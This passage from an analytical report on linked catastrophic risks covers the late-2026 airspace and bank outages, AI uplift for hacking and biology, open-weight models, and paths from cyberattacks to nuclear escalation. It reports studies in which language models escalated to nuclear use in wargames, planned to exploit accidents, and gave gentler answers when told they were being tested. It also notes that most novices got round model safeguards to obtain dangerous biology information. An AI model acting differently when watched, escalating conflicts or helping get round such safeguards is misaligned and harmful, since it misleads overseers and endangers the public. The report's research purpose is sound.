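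About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the halt began, and all of them landed safely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds had kept working, but *FAA leader to face Congress* (Funk, 2026) reports that the trouble at times affected both the primary and backup lines. As at the Arkema plant in Crosby, the backup was vulnerable to the same event as the equipment it was meant to replace. *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days.

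The government at first attributed the outage to the replacement of copper cables with optical fibre. By 1 December the explanations had become more specific. L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible and that the change to fibre had made this worse. AP's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026) reports that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress the outage was caused by installing a new router on a flawed fibre line. *L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026) reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose device L3Harris had installed, said the device worked exactly as configured.

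The companies have an interest in blaming each other's equipment, so the root cause is less certain than the sequence of events. The accounts agree that a flood of messages from a few sites destabilised a national network, which makes the outage a cascade. The FAA found no indication of a cyberattack, and none of the explanations involves AI. The outage is still a useful comparison because it shows how far disruption from a routine upgrade can spread through old equipment, even when nobody is hurrying to patch a flaw.

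### The bank and NSA outages

Within days of the airspace outage, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had outages too, and an internal communications system failed at the US National Security Agency (NSA). *The Washington Sun* reported that bank executives and NSA officials had told Congress the cause was a rush to patch flaws that AI had found. One congressional official told the paper that they were installing "more than the system was designed for" (Tangermann 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*).

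That report relied on three anonymous sources. The fact-checking site Crosscheck examined three of the report's claims in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) and rated two unproven and one misleading. It found that the official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted the report.

Other evidence supports part of it. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA outage and the bank outages. On 24 November, after Crosscheck's article, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reported that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, had publicly blamed AI-related cybersecurity patching.

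Moynihan is in a position to know, although a bank may prefer to attribute an outage to its own care over security. The patching explanation is therefore probable for Bank of America, but it remains disputed for JPMorgan and the NSA. Neither Moynihan nor Warner's spokesperson applied it to the outages that Microsoft, Apple and United Airlines had the same month.

If the explanation is right, the sudden supply of newly found flaws was the common cause of these outages. AI would have coupled the banks by making them all change their systems at once, as in the example of the two banks, even if they shared no cloud provider, network or software. It would have done so without attacking anything or making an error.

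### Attacks that AI runs by itself

*Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes Google's announcement that it had for the first time identified attackers who used AI to find weaknesses and launch cyberattacks with no human involved. VandeHei and Allen name no outage caused by these attacks. Google's finding is good evidence that attackers now use AI in this way, but not that they have disabled a power grid or a bank.

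The OT Cyber Coalition, in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, goes further. This industry group, which campaigns on the security of industrial control systems, held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It concluded that attackers already use AI to find and compromise industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is more cautious about timing. It strongly expects malicious software powered by AI to feature in ransomware attacks on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Coker. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

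The number of skilled people available to run attacks partly limits how many can happen at once. An AI that attacks without human help could weaken that limit. A small group could then strike several infrastructures in the same week, even if those infrastructures shared no equipment.

### Were the events connected?

VandeHei and Allen think the November troubles were most likely a first wave of unintended consequences from powerful AI. American officials disagree. *Inside the secret briefings* (Ibbetson, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, saw no sign of a coordinated cyberattack, and that the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, saw no reason to believe the incidents were linked.

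Clayton could be right and Rubio wrong, because outages can be linked without a coordinated attack. A shared rush to patch would connect the banks with the NSA without any attacker. It would not connect either of them with the airspace outage, since nobody has documented a link between that outage and flaws found by AI. The airspace outage and the refrigerator attacks both involved ageing equipment, which explains why the systems were fragile but not why they failed in the same month.

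The timing alone is weak evidence. Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA all had outages within about a week. If outages this prominent occur independently and average one a week, four or more would fall in the same week about once a year. If they average one a fortnight, this would happen only about once in 11 years. How surprising the cluster is therefore depends on the normal rate, which is hard to estimate because it varies with what counts as prominent. Journalists probably also paid more attention to bank outages once the airspace had closed, which would make the cluster look denser than it was.

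The companies' maintenance records would be much better evidence. They should show which patches staff installed before each outage, whether removing a patch ended the outage, and whether AI had found the flaw the patch was meant to fix.

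## Can one AI system raise biological and cyber risk at the same time?

The AI models that find flaws in banks' software can also answer questions about virology, because developers train one general-purpose model on material from almost every field. If such a model became available without safeguards, it could help a hacker and an amateur biologist at the same time, making it a common cause of cyber and biological hazards. The size of each risk depends on how much the model helps each of them, and so far models seem to help hackers more.

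### How one model could be a common cause

The Federation of American Scientists describes AI's capabilities as dual-use, meaning that people can use the same skill for good or harm. A system that helps a researcher analyse a biological dataset may also make harmful experiments easier, and one that helps defenders find software flaws may help attackers exploit them faster.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps from AI to mass harm for six kinds of catastrophe. The path for biological weapons runs from a model with dangerous skills to the release of a biological agent, and then to mass injury and death. Cyberattacks have a separate path. If one model has the skills for both, both paths start with that model, which is easy to miss when they are on separate diagrams.

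Both paths could open in several ways. A developer could make the model open-weight by publishing its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that anyone can run and alter a copy. A thief could copy the weights of a closed model, which users can normally reach only through its developer's service. Or a safeguard could fail, for example if users found a way around a model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

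Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control how anyone uses the model's skills in biology, hacking or any other field. If the weights are stolen, the developer loses the same control, but at first only over the thief's use. The developer can still repair a failed safeguard, and the failure may expose only one field if biology and hacking have separate filters.

### What AI adds in the laboratory

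Uplift is the ability a person gains from AI beyond what other available tools provide. In biology, researchers have found large uplift on computer-based problems but little in hands-on laboratory work.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

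Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One had only the internet, while the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They received safety training but no instruction in the methods.

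Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could not distinguish a modest benefit from none. When Hong and colleagues pooled results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The AI group got further through the work. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

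The models had looked much more capable in written tests than they did in the trial. OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation group whose researcher helped run the trial. One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, know-how that people acquire only by practising. Another is that the models often gave wrong advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* when they analysed the participants' conversations with the models. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the trial probably understates what a novice could gain today.

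Some biosecurity researchers think tacit knowledge was never much of a barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but experienced scientists may forget how hard the basics are. In the eight-week trial, 144 of 153 participants did not complete the core tasks, although someone with more time might do better.

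People with scientific training may gain more. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial in which 33 PhD-level biologists wrote plans for catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but the assessors judged none of the plans fully viable. The trial did not test laboratory work. In September 2026 Anthropic also described five worrying cases of scientists using its Claude models for biological research (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Such users already have some of the practical skill that the novices lacked.

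### What AI adds to hacking

A model can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, so its user needs less skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the flaws Bank of America hired contractors to patch. The review combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can write an exploit, a method of attacking through a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they were looking at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

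Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview had made a similar leap in finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to 100 million dollars' worth of access to the model for securing important software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this work are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

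Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated computer network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on these multi-step attacks. AISI also measures how long a cyber task a model can complete without help. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

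As of July 2026, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The results therefore probably overstate how well a model would do against a well-protected company, though many companies are not well protected.

The evidence from the two fields is hard to compare directly because the biology trials measured what people could do with AI, whereas the hacking tests mostly measured what AI could do alone. A 1.4-fold improvement and a seven-month lead are not on the same scale. Still, an AI can finish many of the hacking tasks itself, while a person has to do the laboratory work, and most novices failed at it.

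### Can developers remove one skill and keep the rest?

AI has improved in both biology and hacking over the past few years, but it can improve sharply in one without doing so in the other. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi judged that Mythos Preview had crossed a frightening threshold in cybersecurity but probably not in other fields.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of its open-weight model Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes training the model on hundreds of kinds of task together and reports gains in every one. The model also got better at hacking, a skill Moonshot had tried to hold back. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot attributed the improvement to security material in its general training data and security exercises among the training tasks.

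Moonshot removed the security material from both places but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then tested how well the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent.

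The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but cancelled only about a sixth of the gain since K3. Much of the rest probably came from better programming and greater persistence on long tasks, which are also the skills customers want. Maier goes further and writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, but this seems to conflict with the security exercises in its training.

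Other developers might be able to separate the skills more cleanly. Moonshot filtered the data late in training, after K3 had already acquired whatever security skills it has, and the filter may have missed some material. A developer who filtered the data from the start might remove more.

The test was Moonshot's own, but independent testing also found that a great deal of skill remained. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 is a closed model from June 2026, so within about five months anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability.

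Biological skill may be easier to remove than hacking skill, because learning how programs work also teaches how they break but doesn't teach virology. Moonshot's comparison covered only hacking, so it didn't test this. If a developer removed one of the two skills completely, the model could raise only one of the hazards and would no longer be a common cause. But an attacker put off by Moonshot's cuts could use another model, such as DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scored 85.7 per cent on Moonshot's test.

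### Why shared skills need not cause simultaneous incidents

Critics of the common-cause argument can point out that biological and cyber attackers face different obstacles. A hacker can do harm using only a computer, and may need only hours. A biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and may spend weeks on failed experiments. Suppliers may also notice suspicious purchases, although Gounder points to gaps in the screening of DNA orders. A model that gave both attackers excellent advice on the same day might therefore lead to a cyberattack that week and no biological attack at all.

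Forecasters expect these other obstacles to matter. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. Their forecast is a judgement, but it suggests that the danger does not rise in proportion to laboratory results.

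A simple calculation shows how strongly a shared model might link the two risks. Suppose that in one year out of ten a new model raises the chances of both a serious cyberattack and a biological attack, and that the two are otherwise independent. The last column compares how often both happen in the same year with the rate an analyst would get by multiplying their correct long-run averages.

| Rise in the chance of a cyberattack | Rise in the chance of a biological attack | Both in one year, compared with independence |
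|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | None | 1.0 times as often |
| Fivefold | 1.4-fold | 1.1 times as often |
| Fivefold | Twofold | 1.2 times as often |
| Fivefold | Fivefold | 1.7 times as often |
| Tenfold | Tenfold | 3.0 times as often |

If the model hardly helps one kind of attacker, the coupling is weak, however much it helps the other. Most of the added danger then comes from amplification. In the row with a fivefold and a twofold rise, years with both attacks become 90 per cent more frequent than without the model. Updating the two averages separately and multiplying them would already give a 54 per cent increase.

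### Attackers who combine methods

The calculation assumes that biological and cyber attackers act independently. A single group could instead plan both attacks to coincide, for example by disrupting computer systems to slow the response to an outbreak.

Even a few such groups could matter more than the model's general effect on both hazards. If two hazards each have a 1 per cent chance per year, and one in a hundred events of each kind comes from a combined attack, both happen in the same year about twice as often as they would by chance. That is a stronger link than the one in the table, where the model raises both chances fivefold.

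A group that wanted to combine biological and cyber attacks once needed both a biologist and a hacker. A general-purpose model could partly replace either, though current evidence suggests it would replace the hacker better. The more plausible danger is therefore a group with scientific training that gains the ability to hack, rather than a group of hackers that learns laboratory work. So far this is an argument about what is possible, because neither the laboratory trials nor the hacking tests involved combining the two methods.

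### Open-weight models

Open-weight models strengthen the common-cause argument because their developers cannot withdraw them after release. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use this time to fix flaws before open models offer similar ability without the same safeguards.

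Open models have weak safeguards even before users alter them. British and American government testers examined one such model, Kimi K3, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reports that the model helped with offensive cyber tasks without objecting, although it was well behind the leading American models. Users can also alter open models so that they stop refusing requests. Models altered this way had almost no safeguards left in a pilot test of responses related to terrorism, described in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point.

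Removing a model's safeguards can expose its biological and cyber capabilities together, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The danger from the biological capabilities is less certain, because AISI tested only hacking and warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. The gap of 4 to 7 months between open-weight and frontier models may therefore not apply to biology.

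Publishing a model also differs from the bad year in the table because publication is permanent. Once everyone has access to the model, both hazards may stay higher from then on. A steady increase of known size would raise both hazards without linking them.

Analysts do not currently know the size of the increase, and this uncertainty links their estimates of the two hazards. If there is a 10 per cent chance that freely available models have made both kinds of attack five times as likely, and a 90 per cent chance that they have changed nothing, the calculation is the same as in the fourth row of the table. Someone who combined the average estimates from a biologist and a security specialist would underestimate how often both attacks happen in the same year, because the two specialists could be wrong for the same reason.

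## Could a cyberattack or an infrastructure failure lead to nuclear escalation?

A cyberattack or a blackout would most plausibly lead to nuclear war through a series of misjudgements. In the scenario that worries specialists, an important system fails in a nuclear-armed country, and nobody knows whether the cause is a fault or an attack. The failure seems to threaten the country's ability to detect incoming missiles or to send orders to its own. Its leaders think they have little time and respond with force, and the conflict becomes nuclear. Because several of these steps are human decisions, people would have more chances to stop the escalation than they had in the Italian blackout of 2003, when automatic equipment spread the failure within seconds.

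The conditional probabilities along the chain multiply, so small changes compound. If AI made each of the six links 20 per cent more likely, the chain would become about three times as likely. If AI instead made five links 20 per cent more likely but cut the probability of the other by two-thirds, for example by quickly showing that an outage was a fault rather than an attack, the chain would become about 17 per cent less likely. Nobody has measured these probabilities, but the links can be examined one by one.

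*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026, Texas National Security Review) distinguishes deliberate nuclear use from inadvertent escalation and accidental use. In inadvertent escalation, conventional military operations have nuclear consequences that the people who ordered them did not intend. In accidental use, a misunderstood order or a failed safety mechanism causes a launch that nobody chose. The scenario above is mainly inadvertent escalation, because the leaders choose to act but misunderstand what they are responding to.

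### When nobody knows the cause

Finding out why a system failed can take much longer than a crisis allows. More than two weeks after the American airspace outage of November 2026, the companies involved still disagreed about its cause.

The Federation of American Scientists lists misinterpretation first among four ways AI could make crises less stable. An AI program that analyses intelligence may produce a strange result because its data are poor. Analysts who cannot trace how the program reached it may take it for a sign of enemy deception, or they may dismiss a real warning because it looks strange. A rival government then has to interpret their reaction, perhaps with AI of its own, and may mistake their confusion for preparations for war.

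Schneider considers false data a greater danger than broken equipment. Modern warning networks have so many sensors that deceiving a few achieves little, and programs that compare the readings can discard the false ones. But an attacker who altered data at the centres that process these readings could mislead everyone who relies on them. Even a small manipulation might lead operators to distrust all their information, especially if they do not understand the algorithms that handle it. AI could therefore protect against small deceptions but make a successful large one worse.

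Governments can keep an outage from leading to nuclear escalation by waiting to learn its cause. In November 2026, American officials said they saw no sign of a coordinated attack, and the outages led to no military response. Officials might have interpreted the same outages quite differently during a confrontation with another nuclear power.

### Forces that share sensors and communications

Conventional and nuclear forces are entangled if they rely on the same sensors, communications or weapons platforms. Schneider quotes the nuclear security expert James Acton, who argues that both sides in a war between the United States and China or Russia would have strong incentives to attack such shared systems. An attack meant to weaken the other side's conventional forces could also damage its nuclear command system, and the side under attack might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

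This can lead to what strategists call crisis instability. According to Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), it could arise if a state feared that a pre-emptive strike would disarm it almost completely. That fear would give the state a reason to use its weapons before losing them.

Entanglement has grown as sensors have become digital. For most of the nuclear age, the few satellites that warned of strategic missile launches seldom did anything else, so an enemy fighting a conventional war had little reason to attack them. Many sensors now support both nuclear warning and conventional operations. AI gives armed forces a reason to combine the two further, because it can analyse enormous amounts of data if they bring the data together in a few large centres, which are tempting targets even in a limited war.

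The Federation of American Scientists lists escalation across domains as another of its four mechanisms. It describes one link between conventional and nuclear forces and another between cyber and physical attacks. In the second case, it says, a government that loses important systems to hackers may respond with missiles or bombs to restore control or deter further interference.

An ordinary blackout could also disable a data centre that nuclear forces use. Schneider expects generators and other backups to keep the interruption short, so cutting the power would mainly help an attacker who was ready to strike at once. The interruption could last longer if the backups failed for the same reason as the main supply, as they did at the Arkema plant in Crosby.

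Breaking into nuclear command systems is very hard. Lindsay writes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that the difficulties of gaining remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated". Acton considers the networks involved in nuclear operations almost certainly among the most secure anywhere, though experts broadly agree that perfect security is impossible. An attacker must get to a cable or come within range of a radio relay to reach many of the communication links, and better AI hacking does not remove that obstacle. But even a failed attempt could be dangerous if the defenders discovered it during a crisis and misjudged its purpose.

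Separating nuclear from conventional networks would reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation, but Schneider points out that it could also make a deliberate first strike more attractive. If the separate nuclear network depends on a few large hubs, an attacker knows exactly what it is hitting and can be more confident of crippling the network. A separate network with many small nodes would resist cyberattacks best, but it would also be the least efficient and most expensive design.

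### The 1983 false alarm and the time to decide

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

The case shows that a machine error can start escalation close to the point of nuclear launch, without an attacker or an outage. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Texas National Security Review), thinks nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is hard to know, since his superiors would still have had to believe the report and order a launch. The incident is good evidence that warning systems fail and that one person's judgement can be an important safeguard, but it gives little idea of how often such safeguards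 work.

Horowitz's main worry about AI's role in this kind of escalation is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over better evidence. He cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it didn't flag, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always correct. In 2003, crews of American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft because they trusted the system's identification of targets too much.

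A more accurate warning system could be more dangerous if people trusted it too much. Suppose an old system gives ten false alarms per decade and its operators believe one in 100 of them. They would believe a false alarm about once a century. If an AI system gave only one false alarm per decade but its operators believed one in five, they would believe a false alarm about every 50 years.

It would also be hard to know how accurate such a system was. Developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, because there have been hardly any real ones. A long record of correct reports in peacetime would be weak evidence of how well it would perform in a war.

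AI can also speed up analysis and communication, which leaves leaders less time to check information or consult others before they decide. The Federation of American Scientists considers this loss of time the most important of its four mechanisms. A government that pauses may fear looking weak. Horowitz adds that leaders who expected a very fast conventional defeat might adopt riskier nuclear procedures, such as planning to launch on warning (firing before incoming missiles land) or giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons.

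AI could also give leaders more time by processing warnings faster. If missiles took 20 minutes to arrive and AI cut the time needed to detect and analyse the launch from six minutes to two, leaders would have 18 minutes left instead of 14. They would benefit only if they used the extra time to check the warning. If they adopted a policy of launching on warning because of the technology, they would have to decide within those 18 minutes, whereas a government prepared to retaliate later could wait to see whether the attack was real.

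Horowitz expects armed forces' trust in AI to change as they gain experience. They may trust it too much at first, then too little after some accidents, and so ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. Eventually their trust should match how well AI performs. He bases this on the history of other technologies, since there is almost no evidence yet on AI in nuclear systems. Schneider reports that people have so far tended to be overly cautious about nuclear false alarms, particularly when a cyber weakness might have caused them, so Petrov's scepticism may have been less unusual than his fame suggests.

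### A third party that provokes a war

A third party could try to start a war between two nuclear states, for instance by staging an attack that one of them would blame on the other. Strategists call this catalytic war. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2021 article by James Johnson on how AI and autonomous weapons affect the risk of such a war. In one scenario Horowitz describes, a third party hacks or deceives an AI program that detects missile launches.

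An attacker trying to provoke escalation by framing another country would have to gain access to an important system, leave evidence that pointed to that country, and do this when the victim was ready to believe it. AI could help the attacker hack the system and forge messages or recordings. It could also let a small group attempt what once required a state's intelligence service. Such a group would probably find it easier to attack civilian systems during an existing confrontation than to break into a nuclear warning network.

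The deception would also have to last. The country wrongly blamed would have a strong reason to prove its innocence, and could share evidence or help look for the real attacker. A catalytic attack is therefore most dangerous if leaders feel they must act within minutes, or if the two governments have stopped talking. The danger is still hypothetical, but it exists even if neither nuclear state wants a war.

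### From a military response to nuclear use

Sceptics' best evidence concerns what happens after a cyberattack. Schneider reviews research on past cyber operations, conventional wars, wargames and surveys, and finds that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises and sometimes calm a crisis. Cyber operations usually have limited physical effects, provoke less emotional reactions than bombs, and may give governments more room to bargain.

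Most of these studies date from 2015 to 2020, before AI could carry out attacks by itself. They also cannot rule out rare disasters. If researchers studied 300 cyberattacks and none had led to military escalation, they could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one in 100 such attacks escalates. Attacks on nuclear command would be a small and unusual part of that sample, so their risk of escalation could be higher.

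Another objection, summed up in the title of Erik Lin-Greenberg's 2024 essay *Wars Are Not Accidents*, is that leaders choose to go to war. Horowitz notes that leaders want to keep control over escalation and armed forces want weapons that work, so they have strong reasons not to hand nuclear decisions to unreliable machines. This is a good argument against the fear that a computer will launch missiles by itself, but a weaker one against the fear of inadvertent escalation, because leaders can choose war on the basis of a mistake.

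The remaining mechanism that the Federation of American Scientists describes is irreversibility. Once leaders have responded to false information with force, the mistake becomes harder to correct. Nobody can take back a missile strike, and leaders who discover the error may still press on to avoid looking weak. The other side has meanwhile seen a real attack and has good reason to respond, whatever caused the first misunderstanding.

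Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some form of commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed to this principle in November 2024 (Ford, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*). It also has support among American conservatives. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) argues that the American military should use AI to understand how conflicts escalate, but that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

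These promises would help prevent an automatic launch, but they would do much less to ensure that the people in charge receive accurate information. A president could keep the promise and still order a strike because an AI program wrongly reported an attack.

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to take risks with AI depends largely on its confidence in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident state can wait and has little reason to take such risks. A state that fears losing its weapons may be tempted to automate, and Horowitz gives North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples. Schneider notes that a 2022 North Korean law threatens nuclear use if a fatal attack on important strategic targets appears imminent. A mistaken warning would be especially dangerous in such a country.

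AI could weaken this confidence by helping to find missile launchers on land and submarines at sea. Horowitz doubts that it will soon make a disarming strike practical. An attacker would have to locate all the mobile launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and tracking submarines would require vast numbers of sensors and better batteries and communications. But leaders act on what they believe about their weapons, so exaggerated claims about AI surveillance could alarm a government even if its submarines remained well hidden.

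An attacker's overconfidence may matter as much as the victim's fear. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used wargames to study cyber threats to nuclear command, and drew attention to the role of confidence and "perhaps-misplaced certainty". A state that believes it can disable its rival's weapons might take risks it would otherwise avoid. An AI that reported many apparent weaknesses in the rival's systems could encourage this belief, even if some proved useless.

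### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

Armed forces have begun testing language models for planning and analysis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) studied how such models behave when they play national leaders. They tested five models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, a single model played all eight imaginary nations for 14 turns, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models showed some form of escalation, often suddenly, and most escalated even from the neutral start. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

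*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set three newer models against one another in 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each played the leader of a nuclear superpower and could choose anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. For each model, the table shows the share of its games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic strike | Strategic nuclear war |
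|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose strategic war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but the game twice replaced an already extreme move with a full nuclear attack.

Payne built these accidents into the game to imitate miscommunication and technical failure. A move had a small chance of becoming more violent than the model had chosen, and the game informed only that model. Its opponent saw an attack with no sign that it was a mistake, much as in the chain from an unexplained outage to war. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Some models planned to exploit their own accidents, because these made them look dangerously unpredictable.

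GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This fits the concern about shortened decision time. However, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear step, including a threat, the other reduced its own level of escalation only a quarter of the time.

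The games may have encouraged such behaviour, because each had a winner and the instructions described one of the two leaders as tolerant of risk. Real leaders fear for their lives and families, and they have advisers who may object. Payne's results are therefore better evidence that a model's behaviour can change sharply with the situation than that AI advisers would push governments into nuclear war.

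Jensen and colleagues found much lower rates of nuclear use with a simpler test. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In questions about crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Threats were more common. The share of answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Averaged over all the models, that share was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States.

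The same question often produced different answers. The researchers asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. In 24 per cent of cases, it chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear option at least once. An official who asked only once could easily mistake a chance result for an answer the model gives consistently. Jensen and colleagues also cite a finding from Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

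Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what governments do in a crisis, such as sending private messages or asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of the crisis questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time. The benchmark also has no answers from human experts, so it cannot show whether the models are more warlike than the people they would advise. Lamparth and colleagues had earlier compared models with experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China, without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

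Models may also answer differently when told that they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. For half of the 12,800 answers, he added a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. This lowered the average rating from about 21 to 7, and the rating fell for every model. The chance of winning had the most influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 with it, mainly because the models gave less weight to the chance of winning. A defence ministry that told models they were being tested could therefore approve one that would give quite different advice in a real crisis.

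## How do biological emergencies and infrastructure failures worsen each other?

A cyberattack that disables hospitals during an epidemic can kill people. Laboratories, hospitals and vaccine stores need electricity and data, while power stations, waterworks and railways need healthy staff, so an epidemic and an infrastructure failure could in principle keep making each other worse. During COVID-19, a failure of computer systems hampered one country's response, but the disease damaged infrastructure much less than many planners had feared.

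### When infrastructure fails during an epidemic

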